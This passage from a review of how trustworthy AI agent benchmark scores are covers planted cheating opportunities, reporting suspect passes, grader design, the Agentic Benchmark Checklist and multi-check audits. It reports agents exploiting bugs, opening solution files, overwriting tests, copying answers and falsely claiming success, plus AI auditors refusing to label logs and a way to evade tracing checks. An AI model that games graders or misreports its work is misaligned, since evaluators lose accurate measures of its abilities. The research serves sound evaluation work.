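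### Planting opportunities

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of interpretation by planting the shortcuts. The researchers gave agents playing text games access to a simulated file system containing opportunities to cheat. Because they knew where these were, a program could record every use without a judge. They tested 12 models in runs of three consecutive games, and counted a run as cheating if the agent used a shortcut in any of the three.

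| Planted opportunity | Average share of runs in which agents used it |
|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| A hidden file with the solution | 12.7% |
| A file that adds text to what the opponent sees | 3.8% |

The average over the four kinds was 17.2%, but a model's rate for one kind poorly predicted its rate for another. Gemma 4 exploited the bug in 36% of runs but never used the other three kinds. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but tried to influence the opponent in only 5.7%.

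Because the designers control the environment, they can also vary one condition at a time. Five models cheated more as the games became harder, which agrees with Gui's result on programming problems. An explicit ban on hacking reduced cheating in all five but did not eliminate it. Poolside saw the same result with an instruction not to copy solutions. In a series of ten word games, a model that had opened the solution file once almost always did so again.

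The counts are exact only for the weaknesses that the designers planted. An agent that never opens the solution file may still have found one they overlooked. The definition of a hack is also looser than Shao and colleagues' definition, because Roth and colleagues count opening the solution file as a hack even if the agent doesn't use what it reads. The rates also depend on how easy the files are to find, so the 17.2% figure doesn't show how often agents cheat on benchmarks without planted weaknesses.

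The two methods can support each other. A tester can give an auditor ordinary runs mixed with runs that contain planted hacks, and count how many of the planted hacks the auditor misses.

### How to report suspect passes

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail, which would include checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For an audit of individual runs, three numbers are enough to show readers how much depends on the auditor's judgment. If *S* of *N* runs passed, and the auditor judged that *H* of those passes used a shortcut and could not decide about *U* others, the report should give

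score as recorded = *S*/*N*

score with suspect passes counted as failures = (*S* − *H* − *U*)/*N*

number of undecided passes = *U*

For example, suppose that 400 of 500 runs passed, and an audit finds that 60 of those passes used shortcuts and leaves another 25 undecided. Counting all 85 as failures lowers the score from 80% to 63%. If the auditor's clear verdicts are right, between 63% and 68% of the runs earned their reward by the intended route. Passes that the auditor never assessed also count as undecided. An AI auditor can leave passes unassessed by refusing to label them. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 both refused to label the logs when Hall and Thompson gave them METR's instructions.

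Leaving the suspect passes out of the average would give 315 of 415, or 76%. As with crashed runs, that score would be too high, because most of the tasks removed would be hard ones. Counting the suspect passes as failures gives a score that is too low as a measure of what the agent can do, as the gap between 32% and 73% for Opus 4.8 Max shows. To measure that, the benchmark's operators need to close the shortcut and run the agent again.

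## Which design choices make rewards more trustworthy?

Auditors usually find wrong references, weak graders and shortcuts after a benchmark's release, when people have already quoted its scores. Developers can prevent many of these faults while building the benchmark, but most safeguards have drawbacks. For example, an agent's work is easier to grade on a frozen website than on a live one, but a frozen website is less like the conditions in which people will use the agent.

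### One specification or four separate pieces

Developers often write a task's four parts (instruction, environment, reference solution and grader) separately and look for contradictions afterwards. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) calls these contradictions *artifact drift*. A typical case is the gene task, whose reference program discards two samples that the instruction never mentions.

Anchor generates a task's instruction, database, reference solution and grader checks from one source. Someone who knows the work describes the decisions an agent must make, the rules that limit them and what makes one result better than another. An engineer turns this description into a constraint program, which is a set of variables, rules and an objective that software can solve. The developers then sample prices, stock levels and deadlines. The solver either rejects each combination or finds a solution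 and proves that no better one exists. Anchor produces all four parts from the solved program, using the solver's plan as the reference solution.

Rana and Ivanov built 300 tasks this way for ERP-Bench, which tests purchasing and manufacturing work in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and invoices. Suppose two customers each order 10 units, the warehouse holds 5, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. The grader accepts either supplier and any split of the stock between the customers, as long as the plan meets the deadlines and costs no more than the proven minimum. It can therefore accept solutions that nobody wrote down, which a comparison with a single reference database can't do.

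Most of the work comes at the start. Interviews and review with ten practitioners took about 40 hours, not counting engineering time, and led to 29 reusable patterns. Generating 300 tasks from those patterns then took 11 minutes. By comparison, TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated office, took roughly 3,000 person-hours for 175 tasks.

Rana and Ivanov tested the result in four ways. A do-nothing agent earned 0 on all 300 tasks, and the solver's solution earned full reward on all 300. A language model checked whether the parts of each task contradicted each other. Finally, a run that satisfied every rule and still beat the proven optimum would reveal a mistake in the program or the grader, and they found no such run among 16,159.

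These results are good evidence that the four parts agree, but weaker evidence that the tasks are right. If the expert forgets a business rule, the instruction, the reference and the grader all omit it, and the reference solution still passes. The search for impossibly good runs would also miss the omission, because the solver calculated its optimum without the rule. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that the shared specification still needs independent checking.

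*FinCUABuild* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a check. Its system uses eleven AI agents to build tasks about financial office work, and one of them works out the correct end state from the source documents before seeing any proposed solution. Without that agent, the graders' average accuracy score fell from 72.3% to 52.0%. But coordinating separately built parts is hard. Even the complete system, using the same model, produced a task that passed every check for only 31.3% of requests. Developers could combine the two approaches by generating tasks from one specification, then asking an expert who has not seen it to solve a sample using the original business rules.

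Some work does not fit a constraint program, so Rana and Ivanov exclude negotiation, free-text persuasion, tacit managerial judgment and anything whose result lies outside the database. Their instructions also state rules and goals that a real manager might leave unsaid, so an agent that does well on these tasks could still struggle with a vaguer request.

### Checking the end state or the path

A grader that checks only the end state lets the agent choose its route, but it misses violations such as those behind the "corrupt successes" in τ-bench. A grader that checks the path can catch these, but it can also penalise trivial departures from the rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a procedural violation in 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned full reward. One common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The benchmark's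 instructions forbid this, but it may not harm the customer. If one such message fails a run just as an unauthorised refund does, the stricter score will not help an airline choose an agent.

Developers need a reason for each rule about the steps an agent takes. *READY or Not* (2026) recommends choosing these rules separately for each kind of work and basing them only on observable evidence, such as a retrieved document, a tool call or a change of state. For example, an airline can require that the customer's consent appears in the conversation before the booking changes, but it should not require that the agent "considered the policy", because the agent may have done so without recording it.

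*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise for agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. An AI agent first completes each task with the real tools. From that run, a model extracts the effects and intermediate values that any solution should produce. It also lists effects that must not occur, and fixes the order of two steps only if one depends on the other. The tested agent may use any tool on a list of equivalents.

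Accepting any listed tool for a required effect gives less freedom than it seems to, because only 15.5% of the 4,651 required effects list more than one tool. People who reviewed 750 results agreed with about 95% of the grader's passes but only 74% of all its verdicts, so most of the disagreements were about runs it had failed. Comparing final answers would also have caused errors, since the reference answer was fully correct for only 79% of the tasks.

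Developers can also make the environment record the process, so that the end state contains the evidence. ERP-Bench requires each new purchase order to name the sales order it serves, and the grader reads that link from the final database. An airline benchmark could record consent in the same way, provided that only the customer's confirmation can set the field, since a field the agent could set would not be evidence of consent.

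### Frozen copies or live websites

Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on live websites, partly because sites change after developers write the tasks. In OSWorld, they found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks they examined, which lowered one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 percentage points. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of sampled tasks from Mind2Web, a web benchmark, had expired within a year. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that sites block automated visitors and will probably become stricter about it.

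A frozen copy solves these problems but contains only what somebody saved. DynamicMCPBench replays recorded results, so every model sees the same data regardless of the date. If an agent makes a sensible call that wasn't recorded, it gets an error, and an entirely new route to the goal fails. Kamiński and colleagues accept this because live scores would depend on when each model was tested.

A frozen copy of a website also cannot show whether an answer is right today. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for live sites in *EverydayBench*, which has 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. The tasks have no reference answers. Instead, programs check properties such as arithmetic and format, and a language model compares the agent's claims with the current version of the pages the agent cites. A model judge then uses these findings and a rubric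 to score each part of the result.

When Huang and colleagues graded the same saved outputs again, the mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Changes to the web pages are a more likely cause than random variation in the judge, which should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. The usual re-grading test would count this decline as poor consistency, even though a recommendation deserves a lower score if, for example, the recommended bag has become more expensive. Some of the decline may also come from pages that became unavailable, which does not make the original claims wrong.

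Comparisons between agents were steadier. Huang and colleagues ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and graded each set promptly. The scores showed no systematic decline, and the changes were small compared with the gaps between the agents. Three agents are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests running and grading all agents within the same few days. Comparing a new agent's fresh outputs with another agent's month-old outputs could give the new agent an advantage of about 7.5 points.

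Live tasks also need ongoing maintenance. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes KNOWS, a benchmark of research and presentation tasks on the web that were meant to depend on neither the date nor a single site. The paper still lists 23 web addresses and 20 tasks with answers taken from websites, and the developers promise to check them all by hand periodically. They also archive each old version so that earlier scores can still be interpreted. A frozen environment is better for comparing successive versions of an agent, while a live one is better for claims about how useful an agent is now.

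### Pass or fail, or graded credit

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks and found two problems with pass-or-fail rewards.

Pass-or-fail scoring is too coarse to separate similar agents. In September 2026, the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of each other, with neighbours typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Strengthened tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. A uniform rejection rate would hardly have changed the order, but the rates ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%. Even after allowing for chance, their spread was about 2 points, several times the usual gap between neighbours.

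The strengthened tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of agents that were ranked next to each other and not exactly tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order within these pairs was mostly noise. The strengthened tests did help identify the leaders, shrinking the group that could not be distinguished from first place from 23 agents to 5. Leaderboards could show such groups instead of individual ranks.

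Another problem with pass/fail scoring against a reference is that an agent gets no credit for doing better than the reference. ALE-Bench uses 40 programming contests in which entrants compete to find the best solution to an optimisation problem. Its official score separates the ten best models into three groups. If a run instead passes by matching the median human contestant's score, five models pass 39 of the 40 contests and all ten are statistically tied, although nearly half of all runs beat that score. Raising the threshold to the contest winner's score separates the newer models better, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then score zero on every contest.

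Dong and colleagues propose a clipped log-ratio score. *J* is the measured quantity, such as running time, *J*_base is its value at a baseline, and *J*_ref is its value for a strong reference solution. *G* is 1 if the work passes every correctness check and 0 otherwise.

score = *G* × min(3, max(0, log(*J*/*J*_base) / log(*J*_ref/*J*_base)))

Suppose a program takes 80 seconds at the start and an expert's version takes 40:

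| Agent's version | Pass or fail at the reference | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 0 | 0.42 |
| 40 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 3 (4 without the limit) |
| 5 seconds, wrong output | 0 | 0 |

The logarithm gives equal credit for each halving of the time, and the result is the same whether the time is in seconds or minutes. The limit of 3 is a convention that stops one task from dominating the average. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up real software, the expert's version of one task was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without the limit, that task would have made up a third of the score.

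On ALE-Bench, the new score restores the three groups. Dong and colleagues also re-ran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three of which tied when scored on pass or fail. On a portfolio calculation task that all three always passed, the median speed-up was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two.

Many tasks have no underlying quantity that could be graded. Dong and colleagues found one behind 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests, but none in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld and 20 from τ²-bench. In a τ²-bench airline task, for example, the customer either has the right booking or doesn't. Graded credit can also make a ranking less clear. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring separated the top ten models into four groups, while graded scoring separated them into three. An agent also has more to gain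 from manipulating a measurement when the reward keeps rising with it. In the re-run, two runs passed by reward hacking, though their unusual measurements made both stand out.

Partial credit needs similar care, because an average score of 50% could mean that agents finished half the tasks or that they half finished all of them. ERP-Bench avoids some of this ambiguity by giving an agent that breaks any explicit rule at most part of the 25 points for following the rules, and none of the other 75. It also reports the parts of the score separately. Agents followed every rule in 25.9% of runs and reached the optimum in 17.4%, and the runs that followed every rule averaged 93.4 out of 100 for decision quality. Breaking rules was therefore a much bigger weakness than choosing poor plans, and a single average would have hidden this.

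### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues collected many of these choices in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items in three parts. They drew on 17 benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their experience developing benchmarks.

*Task validity* has ten items. Developers should:

- state the versions of all tools, keep outside services available and handle interruptions to them;
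- clear leftover data between runs, isolate the agent from the answers and keep the environment unchanged over time;
- verify the reference answers, confirm that each task is solvable and supply an automatic reference solver;
- investigate odd results in pilot runs, such as consistent failure on easy tasks.

*Outcome validity* has 20 items, and which ones apply depends on the kind of grader:

| Grader | What the checklist requires |
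|---|---|
| Text matching | accepts equivalent wording and extra words; handles negation; resists guessing and lists of every possible answer |
| Language model | has evidence of accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people; resists manipulation |
| Software tests | people have verified the tests; objective measures such as code coverage support their quality; they cover edge cases, varied and relevant inputs and all relevant code; they are not flaky |
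| State comparison | includes every acceptable end state; checks relevant and irrelevant data; trivial changes cannot pass |
| Answers to multistep problems | the task states the required format; guessing is unlikely to succeed |
| Quality measure | an agent cannot score well without doing the task |

*Benchmark reporting* has 13 items. Developers should make their data and grading software open, protect against leaked test data, plan for updates, and state clearly which ability the benchmark measures and whether it evaluates a model or a whole agent. They should also describe their efforts to find flaws, discuss and measure the effect of those that remain, report statistical uncertainty, and explain how to interpret the results. For the last two items, they should report scores for people or other non-AI baselines and for trivial agents.

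Zhu and colleagues gave one point for each item that a benchmark satisfied. The project's website, where Zhu, Jin and colleagues present *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, lists the percentages:

| Benchmark | Outcome validity | Task validity | Reporting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 100 | 90 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| Cybench | 100 | 100 | 69.2 | 89.7 |
| GAIA | 100 | 60 | 53.8 | 71.3 |
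| τ-bench | 50 | 100 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| OSWorld | 66.7 | 80 | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| SWE-Lancer | 50 | 80 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 | 100 | 30.8 | 60.3 |
| BIRD | 50 | 60 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| WebArena | 50 | 40 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| KernelBench | 0 | 80 | 53.8 | 44.6 |

Some failed items led to large errors. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. Replacing them with a test that always passes gave a score of 100% with no work done. KernelBench, a benchmark of writing fast programs for graphics processors, tested the programs on random numbers but never varied the data's shape or memory layout, and so overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. None of the ten benchmarks met every reporting item. Only MLE-bench reported statistical significance,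 and only GAIA included something like a trivial agent, which was a plain search engine.

The percentages show how many safeguards a benchmark has, not how often its rewards are right. τ-bench received full marks for task validity, partly because its developers had checked the tasks by hand, yet nearly half of its airline tasks have known problems. SWE-bench Verified also received full marks, but OpenAI later found flawed tasks in it. The checklist can identify missing safeguards, but measuring how well existing ones work requires known-answer tests and audits of real runs.

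One of the checklist's example answers also needs correcting. For BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, Zhu and colleagues found 11.65% of reference queries wrong in a sample of 500. They adjust an observed score with the formula *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × score, where *e* is that error rate, so 60% becomes 57.7%. The formula assumes that passes and failures are wrong equally often. In practice, a wrong reference will usually fail a correct query and rarely pass an incorrect one, so the true score is probably above 60%.

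The checklist's most direct test was on CVE-Bench, the benchmark of attacks on websites. The team corrected the check that gave credit for a command that had never run, which removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points. In trial runs, the team also noticed that agents always passed the check for another kind of attack, in which they must make a website contact a forbidden server. The agents could reach that server themselves over a shared network, and success rates fell by 10% after the team blocked this route. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement. But Zhu had also led the work on CVE-Bench, so the case doesn't show how much the checklist would help someone who knew the code less well.

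### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can judge these choices only if developers publish them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit after finding two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified. The scores came from different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading they still could not tell whether the scores were comparable.

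The scoring covered eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older question or programming tests. Each paper received 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none on each of five fields.

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
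| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of failures by type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| **Mean** | **0.38** | **0.66** |

None of the eight agent papers reported what the runs cost or identified the environment by a digest (a hash of its contents). Several gave only a name and tag, which the owner can later attach to different software. Scores ranged from 0.20 for SWE-bench and GAIA to 0.70 for AgentBench.

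One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some scores look inconsistent. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers give similar details about model settings, but SWE-bench received 0.5 for them and AgentBench received 1. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think another scorer could reasonably change two or three cells. Changing three by half a point would move the agents' mean by only about 0.04, too little to close the gap. A bigger concern is that the scorer used only abstracts and code repositories for OSWorld and MLE-bench because the full papers failed to load, which may have lowered both scores. The sample is also small and covers only the papers that introduced benchmarks, while later reports of results may disclose more.

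Results from AI companies are hard to compare too. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports on leading models from seven companies and found that only a third of the agent results in a report were comparable with those for the company's previous flagship. The rest differed in benchmark, version, choice of tasks or scaffold.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they suggest that the evaluation software record its settings after every run. That record could fill in the first few rows of this table, but the other rows need separate tests or audits.

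| Publish beside the score | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Versions of the tasks, grader and scaffold; environment digest; model settings; dates of running and grading | whether two scores are comparable |
| Number of tasks, how they were chosen, and runs per task | whether the score covers the whole benchmark |
| Tokens, time and money per run | whether a lead comes from spending more |
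| Graded fraction, and the rule for crashed or void runs | whether missing verdicts count as failures |
| Confidence interval, and pass^k where consistency matters | whether a difference could be chance |
| Scores of the reference solution and a do-nothing agent | whether the task is solvable and what no work earns |
| False accept and false reject rates, with sample sizes | how far grading errors could move the score |
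| Rule violations, with their denominator | whether successes came by permitted means |
| Suspect and undecided passes | how much of the score may come from shortcuts |
| Trajectories and final states | whether someone else would reach the same verdicts |

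## How many recorded successes survive all the checks together?

Most audits look for one kind of fault at a time, so their results don't show how many passes have no faults of any kind. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) applied four checks to the same recorded passes. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, 19 of 84 passes cleared all four (22.6%, 95% interval 15.0% to 32.6%). On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 did (42.2%, 95% interval 35.2% to 49.5%).

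### Four checks on one pass

The first check runs the benchmark's own grader again on the saved output to see whether the run still passes.

The second check traces where the correct values in the answer came from. A program searches for each value in the output of commands the agent ran, the prompt and files the agent read, and text the agent typed itself. If a correct value has no visible source, a language model judges whether the task required a computation, and the run is rejected only if at least two of three votes go against it.

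The third check compares the agent's closing claim with the result of re-grading. The fourth repeats the task and tests whether every score falls in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.0 on a task about annotating clinical variants. Re-grading gave the same result, so the agent's claim of success was true. But the prompt happened to contain the answer, and the agent copied it instead of computing it as the task required. This failed one check, and the success failed a second because five new runs scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success on a task about pricing stock options passed all four checks. All 60 values in its answer came from executed code or input files, and all five new runs scored 1.0.

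### What removed the passes

For Agents' Last Exam, five models each attempted 108 tasks once with the same scaffold, then repeated 50 of them five times. The combined result covers the 84 passes on those 50 tasks. The Terminal-Bench runs came from its public leaderboard and cover five models and 66 tasks. For Terminal-Bench, the recorded run is the first of the five runs, so the stability check adds only four more.

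| Check | Agents' Last Exam: passes that failed | Terminal-Bench: passes that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-grading | 34 | 24 |
| Tracing the answer | 31 | 19 |
| Agent's claim | 7 | 12 |
| Stability | 20 | 68 |
| **At least one check** | **65 of 84** | **104 of 180** |

Re-grading removed the most passes on Agents' Last Exam, and tracing removed nearly as many. On Terminal-Bench, the instability check removed more passes than the other three checks combined. Sediqin and colleagues point out that many Terminal-Bench tasks require the agent to write code, so there are few answer values to copy or make up.

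The four counts for Agents' Last Exam add up to 92, but only 65 passes failed, because some failed several checks. From the separate counts alone, a reader could not tell whether 50 passes had survived or none. Audits that combine checks should therefore publish the overlap, or at least the number left after each step:

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
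| Left after re-grading | 50 | 156 |
| Left after re-grading and stability | 34 | 90 |
| Left after all four | 19 | 76 |

The order of the checks affects how important each one looks. On Agents' Last Exam, 31 recorded passes failed the tracing check. But when tracing came last, it and the claim check together removed only 15, because the earlier checks had already rejected the others.

If the four kinds of failure were unrelated, about 22 passes would have survived all the checks on Agents' Last Exam and 81 on Terminal-Bench. The actual numbers are close to these, so the checks seem to find largely different problems. The claim check is an exception because it confirms a false claim of success only when re-grading shows a failure, so it can hardly reject a recorded pass that re-grading has accepted. It is more useful for runs that failed. Across all bands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made confirmed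 false claims in 55 of 97 runs and Claude Opus 5 in 17.

### How strong is the evidence against a rejected pass?

Some passes were rejected only because they could not be checked. Of the 34 that failed re-grading on Agents' Last Exam, 11 had no usable verdict, usually because the grader could not run offline. Another 9 of the 31 that failed tracing had no verdict. Sediqin and colleagues count these as failures because they want positive evidence for every pass. Of the 74 passes whose graders could run offline, 19 (25.7%) survived.

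Random variation in the grader is unlikely to explain why the other 23 passes failed re-grading, since five repeated gradings agreed on all 108 tasks. The second verdict could still be wrong, because the offline machine may have lacked a file or program that the original one had. This may also have happened with the Django patches whose verdicts depended on the machine.

Re-grading is also stricter than the benchmark's own grading. Most graders in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) first check a basic requirement, such as whether a file opens, and then score quality between 0 and 1. One run that simulated plastic flowing into a mould earned 0.476. Sediqin and colleagues accept only a full pass. Across all gradable runs, 165 of the 210 disagreements between the re-grading and the recorded result were partial scores where the two numbers were identical. Sediqin and colleagues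 therefore report the combined result for recorded passes separately. Dividing the 19 survivors by all 250 runs on the repeated tasks would give 7.6%, which partly reflects the stricter standard.

An untraceable answer does not prove cheating. On Agents' Last Exam, 136 runs failed tracing outright, 122 of them because a correct value had no visible source. The researchers checked all 63 such verdicts for two of the models by hand and upheld every one. These checks confirm that the record contains no computation, but a model can also work out or remember a value without running a command. Both explanations are worth considering because a random number would rarely match the reference.

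Tracing also misses some made-up answers. When the researchers planted the reference value in runs that had looked clean, tracing caught 36 of 38 cases where the value had no source, but only 2 of 45 where executed code had written it. An agent could therefore escape detection by having a script print a made-up number.

The stability results differed between two campaigns in which Sediqin and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, 22 of 87 tasks changed band (25.3%). In the other, 23 of 50 tasks drawn at random from those 87 changed band (46.0%); at the first campaign's rate, about 13 would be expected. Five runs are too few to classify a single task reliably, but chance should move tasks in both directions, so something else, such as a change in the model service, may have contributed to the gap.

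The stability check compares the new runs only with each other, not with the recorded result. One recorded pass by Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0 in all five new runs, so it counted as stable, and it cleared every other check too. Requiring the new runs to match the recorded band would reduce the number of surviving successes from 19 to 18.

Instability also doesn't mean that the benchmark's average is too high. On unstable tasks, the new runs scored lower on average where the recorded result was a pass and higher where it was a failure, as we should expect when runs are selected by their result and then repeated. Across all tasks, the average score rose by at most 0.03 for any model.

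The low survival rate doesn't depend on a single model or on the language-model judge. When three newer models are added, 29 of 133 recorded successes (21.8%) survive. The re-grading and stability checks, which use fixed rules to reach their verdicts, account for 50 of the 65 rejections on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench. However, the intervals are probably too narrow, because the models attempted the same tasks and so their passes are not independent.

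### Why the surviving share is not a success rate

Each added check can only remove passes, so the surviving share falls as auditors add more checks. Even if every pass were genuine, if each check wrongly rejected 10% of them, independently of the others, four checks would leave 66% of the passes and ten would leave 35%.

The surviving share also doesn't account for recorded failures. In Sediqin and colleagues' study, eight recorded failures on Agents' Last Exam passed when re-graded. An audit that examines only recorded passes can't credit the agent for these.

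The four checks measure different things. A pass that fails re-grading may never have been a success, whereas an unstable pass may have been a real success that the agent can't reliably repeat. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* similarly presents its adjusted score, which removes successes that followed exposure to a planted answer, as a view of the observed score for auditors, not a corrected leaderboard.

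### Passing by luck

An auditor can grade how the agent reached a pass instead of accepting or rejecting it. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois did this in *AgentLens* (not the coding benchmark of the same name) for 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

A program first labels each action as exploration, editing, testing or bookkeeping. It then merges several other passing runs of the same task into a branching map of successful routes. A run scores high if it covers much of a known route and moves through the stages in a sensible order. It scores low if it keeps going back or repeating failed attempts. By this measure, 20.2% of the passes were "Ideal", 69.1% were "Solid" and 10.7% were "Lucky". The "Lucky" share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

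| Kind of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| Quick fix with no testing | 19 |
| Valid solution by an unusual route | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The 15 valid solutions are not lucky in the ordinary sense, and excluding them lowers the share to 9.4%. The partial fixes are more serious because, if they are labeled correctly, the tests passed incomplete work. On one task from the Python library Requests, the paper describes two passing runs in which the agent never edited the library's source code. Either the tests accept the unrepaired program or the analysis missed an edit, and both would be measurement faults.

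The method also doesn't fully support the word "lucky". The researchers set the threshold at the score that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, so a "lucky" pass is one that resembles a failing run. The share of lucky passes depends on which runs are used to build the maps, and it fell to 8.3% when the team used a different selection. Repeating the tasks would test for luck more directly, since an agent should fail more often when it repeats a task it passed by luck than one with an ideal pass.

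These figures can't be compared with the 77.4% of passes that Sediqin and colleagues rejected on Agents' Last Exam. *AgentLens* doesn't measure whether the grader would give the same verdict again or whether the agent would succeed again. Its grades are most useful for choosing which passing runs to train a model on, because a direct solution is a better example than one reached after 30 failed attempts.

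### A complete audit of 100 tasks

This invented example shows how to combine the checks without counting any run twice. An airline benchmark has 100 tasks, an agent attempts each task once, and the leaderboard reports 60 passes.

The auditor checks the environment first. Two runs began with bookings left over from earlier attempts, so she voids and repeats them under a rule she set beforehand. Both get the same verdict as before, and the score stays at 60%. She then finds that the grader never ran on 6 of the 40 recorded failures.

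Next, she compares the saved evidence for every run with a checklist for its task, and puts each run in exactly one cell of this table:

| Recorded result | Evidence shows success | Evidence shows failure | Undecidable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 48 | 5 | 7 | 60 |
| Fail, graded | 4 | 28 | 2 | 34 |
| Fail, never graded | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | **54** | **34** | **12** | **100** |

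The grader accepted 5 failures and rejected 4 successes, and 2 more successes got a 0 because nobody had graded them. These errors nearly cancel out. Under the bounds from *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, the agent's success rate is between 54% and 66%, depending on how many of the 12 undecidable runs succeeded. The reported 60% is within that range, even though at least 11 rewards were wrong.

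She should not also apply the correction for a grader's error rates. Each known error is already in the correct column of the table, so the correction would count those errors twice. It would be the right method if she had reviewed only a random sample of the runs.

She then checks the 54 established successes for rule violations, such as changing a booking without consent. She also repeats each of those tasks four times, grades the results with a repaired grader, and calls a task unstable if any repeat fails.

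| | Stable | Unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 34 | 11 | 45 |
| Violation | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| **Total** | **39** | **15** | **54** |

Of the 60 recorded passes, 34 are confirmed by all the checks. Subtracting every problem from the 60 (6 ungraded runs, 12 undecidable outcomes, 9 grader errors, 9 violations and 15 unstable tasks) would leave only 9, but this removes runs that were never passes and counts others twice. The 6 ungraded runs and the 4 wrongly rejected ones were never among the 60, 3 of the ungraded runs are also undecidable, and 4 runs have both a violation and an unstable result.

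| Result | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 60% | verdicts that the benchmark recorded |
| Success rate | 54% to 66% | runs that achieved the outcome |
| Success rate within the rules | 45% to 57% | runs that achieved it without a violation |
| Confirmed passes | 34 of 100 | established successes with no violation, repeated four times out of four |

The ranges in the second and third rows describe only these 100 runs. If the tasks are a random sample of a larger class of work, sampling error widens the range for the success rate to about 44–75%.

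The last row has no upper bound because the auditor did not repeat the tasks with undecidable outcomes, some of which might also have qualified. Ten repeats instead of four would probably have left fewer than 34 tasks. An airline that wants to let the agent change bookings unsupervised would still learn more from that row than from the reported score. To estimate the agent's average success rate over repeated runs, the auditor would have to repeat the failed tasks too, since the agent would probably complete some of them on another attempt.
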